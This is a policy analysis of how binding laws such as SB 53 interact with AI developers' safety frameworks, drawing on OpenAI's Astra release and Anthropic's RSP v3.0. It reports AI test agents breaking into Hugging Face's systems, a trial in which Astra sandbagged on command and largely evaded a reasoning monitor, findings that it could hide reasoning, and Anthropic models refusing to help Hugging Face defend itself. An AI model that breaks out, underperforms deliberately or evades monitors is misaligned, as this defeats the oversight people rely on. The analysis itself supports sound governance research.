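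The phrase does appear in the framework, in a table of risks and safeguards. The risk column describes how a model with High cyber ability, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get past OpenAI's monitoring and containment. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI could fairly argue that the safeguard exists to address that risk, so a model without long-range autonomy does not need it.

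An appendix to the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. It lists arguments OpenAI could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one is that the model lacks the ability to act autonomously. This suggests that OpenAI could satisfy the requirement by producing evidence that the model lacks this ability, but could not skip the requirement for that reason. The critics' reading therefore fits the text better, although OpenAI's fits the apparent purpose of the table.

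The difference mattered in practice because the evidence was thin. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed the model's actions only afterwards, would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI had assumed that the newer model had High cyber ability because it could not rule that out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

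In the system card, OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed, writing that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, found the alleged breach especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little and lets companies change their plans as needed. The state attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office sued OpenAI in November, but over the summer's cyberattacks.

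### Ambiguity under a binding law

Before SB 53, OpenAI could have settled the matter by saying what it had meant, and nobody could have overruled it. Once a law requires a company to comply with its framework, a court may have to decide what the framework means, and the company's explanation becomes one piece of evidence among several. An explanation given on the day of the release, as OpenAI's was, is weaker evidence than one given before the company had a model to sell.

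It is hard to predict whom a court would favour if a framework's wording is unclear. Courts commonly read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they tend to resolve doubts about a penalty in the defendant's favour. Either principle could apply, because a company writes its own framework and the state can penalise the company for breaching it. Developers might respond by writing more clearly or by promising less.

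Another response is to write two documents. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU. Its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic had published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. Having two documents lets a company keep ambitious internal goals without risking a fine each time it falls short. But if a court treats only the compliance document as the legal framework, a stricter promise in the other document may be no easier to enforce than it was before the law. Suppose Larch's developer promises identity checks in its safety policy but only "appropriate access controls" in its compliance framework. If the identity checks were missing, the state would probably have to rely on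 SB 53's ban on misleading statements to act.

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, is the most debated revision of any framework so far. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, compares it with the earlier versions. In the table, ASL-3 is Anthropic's name for the safeguards it already had in place, which include filters on dangerous requests, limits on access and protection of the model weights.

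| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risk acceptable | No such commitment |
| Current safeguards (ASL-3) | Required | Still required, whatever rivals do |
| Protecting weights from hostile states | Required at a higher level of capability | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Later safeguards | Levels set out two steps ahead | Specified one step ahead |
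| AI that automates AI research | Once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable | A higher threshold, at which Anthropic must pursue its published safety goals |
| Public reporting | Reports tied to particular models | Regular risk reports on all public models and some internal ones, and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals |

If Larch's developer copied these changes, it would keep its existing safeguards. It would no longer promise to protect the weights against a foreign intelligence service, and would instead recommend that all developers do so. It would also have no trigger for Larch's main danger, because version 3.0 removed references to cyber operations without giving a reason. The earlier policy had listed cyber operations only as a capability under assessment.

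Anthropic's main argument is that preventing a catastrophe is a collective action problem, because the risk depends on what every leading developer does. It says that if it alone paused to build better safeguards, less careful companies would continue, the overall danger might hardly fall, and Anthropic would lose its position to do safety research and influence others. On this view, the most burdensome safeguards make sense only if everyone adopts them. Anthropic also argued that when a threshold triggered burdensome safeguards, it had a reason not to declare that a model had reached that threshold.

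Critics reply that a pause could have helped to solve the collective problem, because a leading company that stopped earning money from its best model would give governments and rivals strong evidence that it believed its own warnings. A risk report that finds the danger unacceptable and then justifies going ahead would attract far less attention. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Williams and Freund add that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had written that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". By November, Anthropic's chief executive was proposing principles for legislation (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

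Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but came to view it more favourably. They reason that Anthropic could either pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use its escape clause, or drop the promise openly, and they prefer the last option. The escape clause in the first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but from the second version on, Anthropic could do so if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They welcome the risk reports and the Roadmap, but note that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. They think the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other companies react.

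Their argument is a convincing case against keeping a promise the company expects to break, but less convincing as evidence that the promise had been worthless. By Karnofsky's own account, the ASL-3 safeguards took a great deal of effort to develop, and the company did that work under the old policy.

The timing also partly supports the critics. On 10 February Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher, but that "confidently ruling out" this threshold was becoming harder. Two weeks later version 3.0 removed the threshold. By then, however, Anthropic had begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its newest models, which addressed some of the same issues, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

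Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, mostly in smaller ways. In version 3.1, of 2 April, it clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, which does not commit it to pausing. Version 3.2, of 29 April, strengthened outside review by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons and the rules for updates between reports.

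One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap was to build, by January 2027, an internal method of finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal in October 2026. The goal had a measure, a deadline and a test of success, so it was more precise than many of the binding promises in other frameworks. But Anthropic says its Roadmap goals are not "hard commitments", and it had only moderate confidence that it could reach this one.

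### Clauses about rivals

Other companies had escape clauses similar to Anthropic's. Meta's strictest threshold applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it might not apply if another company had a similar model. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework allowed the company to consider how much risk a release would add to the risk competitors had already created.

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allows it to lower its own requirements in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's previous promise not to release any model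 above "medium risk".

The reasoning behind such clauses is sometimes sound. If attackers can already use an equally capable model with no identity checks, the checks on Larch will inconvenience honest customers and stop few attacks. But the argument depends on how easily attackers can switch, and the company making it would save money by dropping the checks.

The clauses can also reinforce one another. Suppose the safeguards on Larch stop 90% of attempts at misuse, and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards stop 30%. Larch's developer decides that attackers will use the rival's model instead, and lowers its own figure to 35%. A third company that also started at 90% sees two weaker competitors and does the same. Both companies are still more protective than the rival, but all three are now close to the lowest standard. OpenAI's condition about overall risk could prevent this if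 someone applied it strictly, but each company can plausibly claim that its own change makes little difference. OpenAI's clause also requires it to keep its safeguards above the rival's, so an improvement by the rival would force OpenAI to improve as well.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy starts with weaker requirements and adds to them if rivals do more or if the company has a clear lead. Previously, the company started with strong requirements and could lower them if rivals did less. It now also promises a significant effort to match any competitor whose safeguards are demonstrably more effective, if the cost is comparable. A company that adopts better safeguards can therefore expect Anthropic to try to match them, but the promise has no effect if no company goes first.

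### OpenAI's planned rewriting

OpenAI also announced, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), that it would "evolve" its Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment. Its reasons included Astra's test results and a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* described the plan as a rewrite of a document that mostly dated from 2023.

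OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but models reached that level before the update. When OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, its announcement still linked to the 2025 version. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers, again with a Critical rating (CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). The 2025 framework did not describe the safeguards such a model needs, because OpenAI had left them for later, so readers had to look for them in announcements about particular models.

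Some of the new safeguards OpenAI described in August are stricter than anything in the 2025 text. For example, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring whenever Astra uses tools. But if a company has described a practice only in a blog post, it can drop that practice without amending its framework, and a law that enforces frameworks may not cover the practice.

### The value of a promise its author can amend

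Developers need some freedom to amend their commitments, because precise promises can turn out to be mistaken. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months. In 2024 the company reported that it had finished one round three days late because its staff wanted to improve the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The same policy called for tests with enough margin to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In one area Anthropic had not designed its tests to show that margin, and it concluded that existing methods could not give confident predictions, so forcing it to keep that wording would not have made anyone safer.

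The work on ASL-3 suggests that a promise can change what a company does even if the company can amend it. OpenAI likewise applied its High cyber safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex when it could have waited for firmer evidence. Both sets of safeguards were expensive but affordable. Anthropic's promise to pause would have cost far more to keep, and the company withdrew it as its models approached the next threshold. A commitment that the developer can rewrite is therefore probably most reliable when the costs are moderate, and least reliable in the rare case where safety requires giving up a leading product.

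The value of a promise also depends on how the company changes it. Anthropic keeps old versions of its policy online, marks the differences in most new ones and published a long explanation of version 3.0, so critics could identify what it had removed and argue about the reasons. This makes a promise harder to weaken, but does not prevent it. At OpenAI, the advisory group that reviews a model also reviews changes to the framework, and the same leaders make the final decision on both. A quarry company, by contrast, has to apply to the planning authority to vary a condition of its permit.

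A law could borrow from that arrangement and still let developers revise their frameworks. It could let them strengthen a framework at once but delay any weakening for, say, 90 days, and apply the weaker text only to models that begin training afterwards. Larch's sales team could still argue against identity checks, but a weaker policy would not apply to Larch. The delay would also keep some bad rules in force for longer, so a regulator would need the power to waive it when a developer can show that a promise was mistaken and not merely expensive.

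## Conditions at training, internal use and release

A delay of that kind would fix the developer's promises on the day Larch's training began, but would not determine when the developer has to keep them. A stage condition can apply before training, during training, when staff start to test and use the model, when selected customers get access, when everyone gets access, or when the developer publishes the weights. As a model moves through these stages, the developer learns more about it but can change less.

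### From the training plan to published weights

| Stage | What the developer knows | What it can still change | What stopping costs | Who outside can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Forecasts from earlier models | Training data, security, whether to train at all | Planning, reserved chips | Usually nobody |
| During training | Tests of unfinished versions | What the model learns, security | Idle chips, delay | Testers the developer admits |
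| Internal testing and use | Tests of a nearly finished model | Refusals, isolation, monitoring, which staff may use it | Most of the training bill, staff's own projects | Testers the developer admits |
| Limited access | How selected customers use it | Refusals, monitoring, the customer list | Delayed revenue | Selected customers |
| General release | How the public uses it | The same measures, after some harm may have happened | Revenue, customers' products | Anyone can test the product |
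| Published weights | In time, whatever anyone makes it do | Nothing in copies others hold | Stopping is no longer possible | Anyone can examine the model |

Before training, the developer can estimate Larch's general ability from the computing power and data it plans to use. Specific abilities are harder to predict, and Belfield (2025) warns in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* that even careful forecasts miss surprises. Some mitigations are easiest at this stage. A developer worried about biological weapons can leave biological sequences out of the training data, which is usually simpler than removing the knowledge later.

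To give outsiders more visibility, Belfield also proposes that companies tell their governments, and where possible the public, when training will start and end, how much computing power it will take, how capable they expect the model to be, how they will protect it, and how many weeks the testers will have. Companies already have this information, so reporting it would cost little compared with the training. Outsiders could also compare the figures and question a company that announced an enormous training run but predicted a modest model. American developers had to report some of this information to the government under a 2023 executive order, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

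Once training is under way, the developer can test checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) recommends that outside evaluators also test checkpoints at regular intervals, to inform the decision on whether to continue training. Problems may be easier to fix at this stage, because the developer can still change which behaviour it rewards. If the developer pauses training, it loses time and pays for idle chips, but the checkpoint preserves the training already done.

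A finished model provides better evidence but also creates new risks. Staff connect it to tools and company systems, and thieves could now steal a complete model. Selected customers then try things the testers did not think of, and many more people do so after general release. Anderljung and colleagues note that users found many abilities of earlier models only after release, for example by connecting a model to other software. While the model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can respond by adding a filter, restricting a feature or withdrawing the model.

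Publishing the weights ends the developer's control over the model, because anyone can copy the file and run it without the developer's permission. If Larch's developer discovered a month later that the model could disable a common type of industrial equipment, the developer could take down its own download page but could not reach the existing copies. It also could not monitor the people using them or prevent anyone from training away the model's refusals. Releasing a safer version would not help much, because attackers could keep the first. Theft has the same result, so protecting the weights matters at every earlier stage.

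A condition on published weights must take full effect before the first upload. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework lists the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment. It also calls for tests that include further training of the model, because outsiders could do the same.

### Early forecasts and late evidence

A condition set before training meets little resistance because the developer has spent little, but it has to be based on a forecast of what the model will be able to do. If experts gave a planned model a 30% chance of reaching a dangerous level, a ban based on that forecast would have a 70% chance of stopping a model that would not have reached that level. A condition set at release can be based on test results, but the developer has more reason to resist it after investing in the model.

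The investment matters even to a developer that reasons perfectly. Suppose, with invented figures, that training Larch costs $500 million, that its benefits would be worth $600 million, and that its expected harm is $200 million. Before training, the project would lose $100 million overall, so the developer should drop it. After training, the $500 million is gone whatever the developer decides, so releasing Larch is $400 million better than shelving it, even though the model is just as dangerous. Real managers also have customers waiting, and may have to explain to investors why they spent so much on a product they cannot sell.

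The First Circuit, the federal appeals court for most of New England, considered this effect in *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1989). Maine's transport department wanted to build a cargo terminal on Sears Island, which was uninhabited, undeveloped and 940 acres in size. According to the First Circuit, the state would have to dredge a channel, clear the island and build a causeway for a highway and a railway line. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, argued that the federal agencies involved had violated NEPA and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop work while the case continued. Such an order normally requires a risk of irreparable harm, and the trial court refused to grant one.

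The appeals court disagreed with the trial court. In an opinion by Stephen Breyer, later a Supreme Court justice, it held that a decision made without proper study puts the environment itself at risk, because the project becomes harder to stop later. It contrasted NEPA with an Alaskan land law that sets standards for the decision as well as the procedure. If an agency breaks the Alaskan law, a judge can later order a different decision, so the harm may be reparable. Under NEPA, a judge can only tell the agency to reconsider, and the agency and the community are less likely to change course the more they have already invested.

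The court required trial judges to take momentum into account, but created no presumption in favour of injunctions. The requirement was enough to change the result for Sears Island, and on 30 May 1989 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine granted the injunction it had previously refused. Courts elsewhere may have been less receptive. A Justice Department brief records an argument that the appeals court in New York, unlike the one in New England, required proof of actual or threatened environmental harm.

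Breyer's contrast between the two laws applies to AI. If the law only requires Larch's developer to write an assessment, a regulator who finds a serious gap after training can order a better one, but the developer will already have spent $500 million. If the law forbids release above a certain level of risk, the regulator can still block the release. Applying the assessment duty early is therefore more important when the standard for release is weaker.

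The comparison is imperfect because clearing an island does immediate damage, whereas a developer can delete an unused model before it harms anyone. But developers do use models internally before releasing them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber abilities broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI learned of the break-in a week after it happened.

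Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that, as part of the test, OpenAI had switched off the production safeguards that protect its products. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that these safeguards would have prevented the break-in. If that is right, an assessment of the product with its safeguards on could have correctly concluded that the product would not cause such a break-in, but still have missed the harm during the test.

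Developers have a good reason to test without safeguards, because an attacker may find a way around a model's refusals. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools. As a result, the most dangerous form of a model may exist only inside the company, before release and before anyone knows exactly what the model can do. A law that first applies at release does not cover this period, even though the release decision depends on tests done during it.

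OpenAI's own rules also covered only part of the period. The safeguards against misalignment at issue in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute applied only to "large-scale internal deployment", and it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment. OpenAI wrote on 18 August that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of frontier models and on the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

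Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had been involved in security incidents. In Meta's case, an independent testing company had misconfigured a system and given the model access to the internet, according to the news report *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). A condition on internal use needs to cover outside testers as well, because it would be of limited value if it bound only the developer.

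The incident also showed a drawback of strict product safeguards. Forlini reports that Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but the models refused, so Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model. Freely available weights are dangerous because their developer cannot restrict them, but the lack of restrictions also made them useful to the victim in this case.

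### Astra from suspicion to release

OpenAI's posts about Astra record in unusual detail how a developer applied conditions at several stages. The April 2025 framework was in force throughout, and it required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. A second rule required additional safeguards during development for any model that had reached the Critical level, or that OpenAI forecast would reach it, whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model.

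The most complete stop came before OpenAI applied either rule to Astra. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then reviewed each type of work before letting it resume.

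On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal activities that did not meet its new security controls and let the others continue. OpenAI also promised to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model.

This fitted the framework's rule on models that might reach the Critical level. It is less clear that it met the duty to halt development. OpenAI could argue that this duty had not yet begun because it had not confirmed the rating. But in February it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High based on a "cannot rule out" finding, and the same caution in August would have meant a full halt. According to Fortune (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing at this threshold to work out further mitigations.

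On 18 August, OpenAI reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, remained on hold. A significant number of other Astra workloads were also paused. Smaller training runs and tests continued, partly to measure the model's behaviour and check the safeguards. A literal halt might have stopped this work too, leaving OpenAI unable to assess how dangerous Astra was. The framework did not define "development", so readers could not tell whether it allowed the smaller runs.

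In the same post, OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system finding suspicious activity, compared with the week it had taken to learn of the July break-in. For the most serious kind of alert, staff were expected to pause the activity unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

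OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. It disclosed this on 1 September, in the post that confirmed the Critical rating. The post also declared that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", which is the framework's test for release. By then OpenAI had described many safeguards that could count as its Critical standard, but they were still spread across announcements, so outsiders had no fixed standard to compare the safeguards against. Because OpenAI announced the confirmed rating and its decision that the risk was acceptable together, the public had no chance to comment between the two.

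General release followed on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI at first limited the advanced cyber abilities to selected testers, and planned to give more defenders access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to write demonstration attacks and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%, according to the OpenAI system card. Forlini reports that the first testers included the US government, but that OpenAI declined to name the organisations in the group.

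### What outsiders could check

No outside body had to approve any of these steps. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*). The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leaders relied on a full safeguards report, while the public received a summary. In the framework, OpenAI promised outside tests of a model's abilities only "when available and feasible".

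Several outside organisations tested Astra before release. Irregular, a security company, found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Evidence of such attacks came mainly from OpenAI's own experts, who watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system without guidance. OpenAI therefore rated Astra more severely than Irregular's results alone would have required.

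Four private red teams looked for jailbreaks and found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. The UK AI Security Institute examined whether Astra could hide its reasoning from monitors, and concluded that it had abilities that might allow this. But the institute could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, and said that limited time had made its analysis less thorough. Anderljung and colleagues had recommended at least six months of outside scrutiny before a frontier model is released. Few developers would accept that now, when several generations of models can come out in six months, but 27 days is a very large reduction.

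These tests covered the model and its safeguards. OpenAI's posts of August and September name no outside body that checked whether the paused work had stopped, whether the new isolation held, or whether the large training run met its conditions before restarting. Outsiders had the least access to the stages at which the Hugging Face incident occurred.

Evidence gathered late in development is also less reliable than it looks. In one trial, OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor reading the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because OpenAI ordered the deception, the trial does not show that Astra would underperform without being told to, and in other tests Astra respected security restrictions more reliably than Sol. But OpenAI concluded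 that it probably could not reliably catch such underperformance if a model attempted it, which weakens any release condition that depends on a low test score.

The case suggests that internal conditions can change what a developer does. OpenAI delayed parts of the work, encrypted checkpoints, and required new versions of Astra to pass an alignment test and a period of restricted use before most staff could access them. It is hard to tell how much of this the framework caused, because the Hugging Face incident and the Astra finding came close together. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident alone.

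Other developers did not face the same condition. When companies write their own conditions for each stage, one can stop at a point where another continues. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in mid-August Anthropic maintained that its most capable models did not require a pause if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed.

### Laws that reach internal use

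California's SB 53 covers internal use mainly through the framework, in which a large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of a model, including the risk that the model gets around oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of that risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries give officials information about internal use that the public does not get, but the developer does not need their approval to proceed.

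The law's other duties are poorly suited to internal testing. A developer must publish a report on a model's risks when it makes the model available to others, so it never has to publish one for a model it keeps in-house. The duty to report incidents mostly applies when somebody is killed or injured, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The developer may not have to report a test that ends in a break-in at another company if nobody is injured. New York and Illinois largely follow the same approach.

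The vetoed SB 1047 would have applied earlier, requiring developers to have cybersecurity protections, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely before training a covered model. Its ban on unreasonable risk would also have covered a developer's own use of a model, but not use solely for training or reasonable evaluation. The Hugging Face test would probably have been exempt from the ban, but not from the pre-training duties.

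Federal policy has focused on release. In August, the Trump administration was developing a process for evaluating models before release, and Axios reported that companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out. California's November recommendations would go further by including independent testing during training and development.

In the EU, the main dispute is about the AI Act's research exemption. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. In October 2026 The Next Web reported, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks*, that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that, because of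 the exemption, the Act does not cover such tests.

One argument against applying the exemption is that it does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's systems were real. But the Act uses that phrase for trials of a system's intended purpose outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. A stronger argument is that the exemption ends once a model is on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe when the test took place, OpenAI would have trouble relying on the exemption for that model.

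The Commission could also point to the duty to mitigate systemic risk. Signatories to the code of practice commit to doing so throughout a model's life, including development before release. This argument works better for a model that is later sold, because the Commission can ask the company how it managed the risk during development. It works least well for the unreleased model in the July test, which OpenAI deactivated. If the exemption covers that model, a developer could run its most dangerous experiments on models it never sells without having to account for them to the EU under the Act.

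### Whether several approvals mean more scrutiny

Supporters of setting conditions at each stage expect each condition to add a check. Critics worry that each approval makes the next one routine, because refusing would mean admitting that the earlier approval was a mistake. American nuclear regulators had the same argument in the 1950s.

In 1956 a company applied to build a new type of reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission issued a provisional construction permit, although its safety advisers had been noncommittal at best about whether the reactor would be safe. Three labour unions argued that the commission should have established the reactor's safety before construction began. A majority of the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the permit in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians* (1961). It held that, at the construction stage, the commission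 needed only reasonable assurance that a reactor of this general type could operate safely at that site. The commission could leave the definitive safety finding until the company applied for an operating licence, when the final design would be available.

The commission insisted that it had not committed itself, writing that the company had been "on notice since before the first shovel of dirt was moved" that it would have to prove the reactor's complete safety. Justice Douglas, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision, did not believe that a warning would be enough, because once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The commission later allowed the reactor to operate, and in 1966 part of its fuel melted, without injuring the public. One accident cannot prove that momentum influenced the licence, but it shows that passing two stages did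 not guarantee safety.

The value of several reviews depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose three reviewers would each miss a serious flaw in Larch half the time. If their reviews are fully independent, all three miss it one time in eight. If the second and third reviewers always follow the first, all three miss it half the time, but the developer can cite three approvals. The extra reviews would then make the public more confident without making Larch safer.

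Astra's reviews were only partly independent. Each stage produced new evidence, and OpenAI's experience with internal use led it to add a similar monitoring system to the public version. But the same advisory group and the same leaders judged the model throughout, and they also had a commercial reason to proceed because, according to Forlini, OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue.

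A regulator could divide the work between stages as in the nuclear process. The commission had to consider the site before construction, because nobody can move a reactor afterwards, but it could judge the details once the design was final. For Larch, a regulator could settle the security of the data centre, the exclusion of dangerous training data and the rules for internal tests before training starts, since these are easy to arrange early and do not depend on precise forecasts. It could decide on customer access once it had test results. A different team could make that later decision, under a rule that money already spent on training does not count as a reason to approve.

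Conditions also need to apply after the last approval. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the model's system card covering dots, which are always-on agents built on Astra. OpenAI's framework requires a new assessment if a significant change in how people can use a model means the existing reports no longer reasonably apply. In unclear cases, its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a change meets that test.

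## How binding duties affect what developers test and declare

Most stage conditions depend on what the developer finds. If Larch's testers report that the model can break into well-defended networks, the developer has to restrict access, tighten security and perhaps delay the release. If they report an inconclusive result, or never run the hardest tests, the developer may not have to do any of this. The main objection to binding duties is that they give the developer a reason to avoid dangerous findings.

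A developer can test less, by giving the model fewer attempts, worse tools or less time. It can also test properly but declare less, without lying, by deciding that an ambiguous result falls just short of the threshold. *Expert Survey* (2025), which covers research priorities in AI reliability and security, notes that developers can have an incentive to understate a model's capabilities to meet regulatory standards. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly argues that commercial incentives may keep companies from thoroughly researching or publicising findings that could worsen their regulatory treatment. These incentives don't prove that developers act on them, and the most direct testimony about their effects comes from inside Anthropic.

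### Karnofsky's account of Anthropic's thresholds

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to focus mainly on its policy, and led the writing of version 3.0. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that the company's models would cross its next thresholds, for weapons of mass destruction and for AI that speeds up AI research, within two years. The policy at the time implied protecting the model weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky saw no way to do that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting releases so severely that the effect would be similar.

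Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he saw little public benefit in doing so. He writes of "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He felt similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

Karnofsky adds that he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He is describing pressure on the people making the judgement, and people under pressure are poor judges of whether it influenced them. He had also pushed for the new policy for about a year, and his account supports the case for it. But his admission is more credible because employees seldom volunteer that their company had a motive to misjudge danger.

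A critic commenting on Karnofsky's essay said that the security standard had been unachievable from the start and that Anthropic's staff had dismissed warnings about it. If so, the problem came partly from choosing an impossible safeguard, and a threshold tied to a demanding but achievable one would distort judgement less. Karnofsky similarly concludes that targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable.

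Version 3.0 relieved that pressure by dropping the implied pause. Williams and Freund point out that keeping the pledge and relying on its escape clause would have created a different distortion, by giving Anthropic a reason to argue that its own release added little to the danger. Dropping the pause leaves Anthropic with less to lose by being candid, but it also removes the duty to pause. A government could instead raise the consequences for developers that remain ignorant of their models' risks.

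### How much ignorance would have to cost

A small model shows how expensive. It is an illustration with invented figures, and it uses six quantities:

- *q*, the chance that a model crosses the threshold;
- *t*, the share of crossings that testing finds, from 0 to 1;
- *k*, the cost of raising *t* from 0 to 1;
- *C*, the cost of the mitigation that a finding triggers;
- *p*, the chance that a missed crossing later comes to light;
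- *F*, what the developer then loses in fines, lawsuits and customers.

The developer's expected cost is

*kt* + *qtC* + *q*(1 − *t*)*pF*

The first term is the cost of testing. The second is the cost of mitigation, which the developer pays only if the model crosses the threshold and the tests detect it. The third is the expected cost of a crossing that the tests miss. Raising *t* from 0 to 1 adds *k* + *qC* and saves *qpF*, so more testing lowers the developer's expected cost only when *pF* exceeds *C* + *k*/*q*.

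Suppose Larch has a 20% chance of crossing the threshold, full testing costs $1 million, mitigation costs $100 million, and one in ten missed crossings is discovered. Then *C* + *k*/*q* is $105 million, and *F* must exceed $1.05 billion for testing to pay. That is far more than the fine for a single violation under any of the three state laws, so lawsuits and lost customers would have to account for most of *F*.

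| Change to the example | *F* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | $1.05 billion |
| Testing is free | $1 billion |
| Testing costs $50 million because it delays the release | $3.5 billion |
| Mitigation costs $50 million | $550 million |
| Half of missed crossings come to light | $210 million |
| A finding triggers no mitigation | $50 million |

Subsidising the tests would hardly help, because mitigation accounts for most of the cost, and delay matters much more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that holding back a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. The developer bears that risk with every model, including the four in five that never cross the threshold. A regulator's most promising option is probably to make missed crossings more likely to be discovered. This is difficult for AI, because investigators of a cyberattack may not learn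 which model the attacker used, let alone what its developer could have discovered beforehand.

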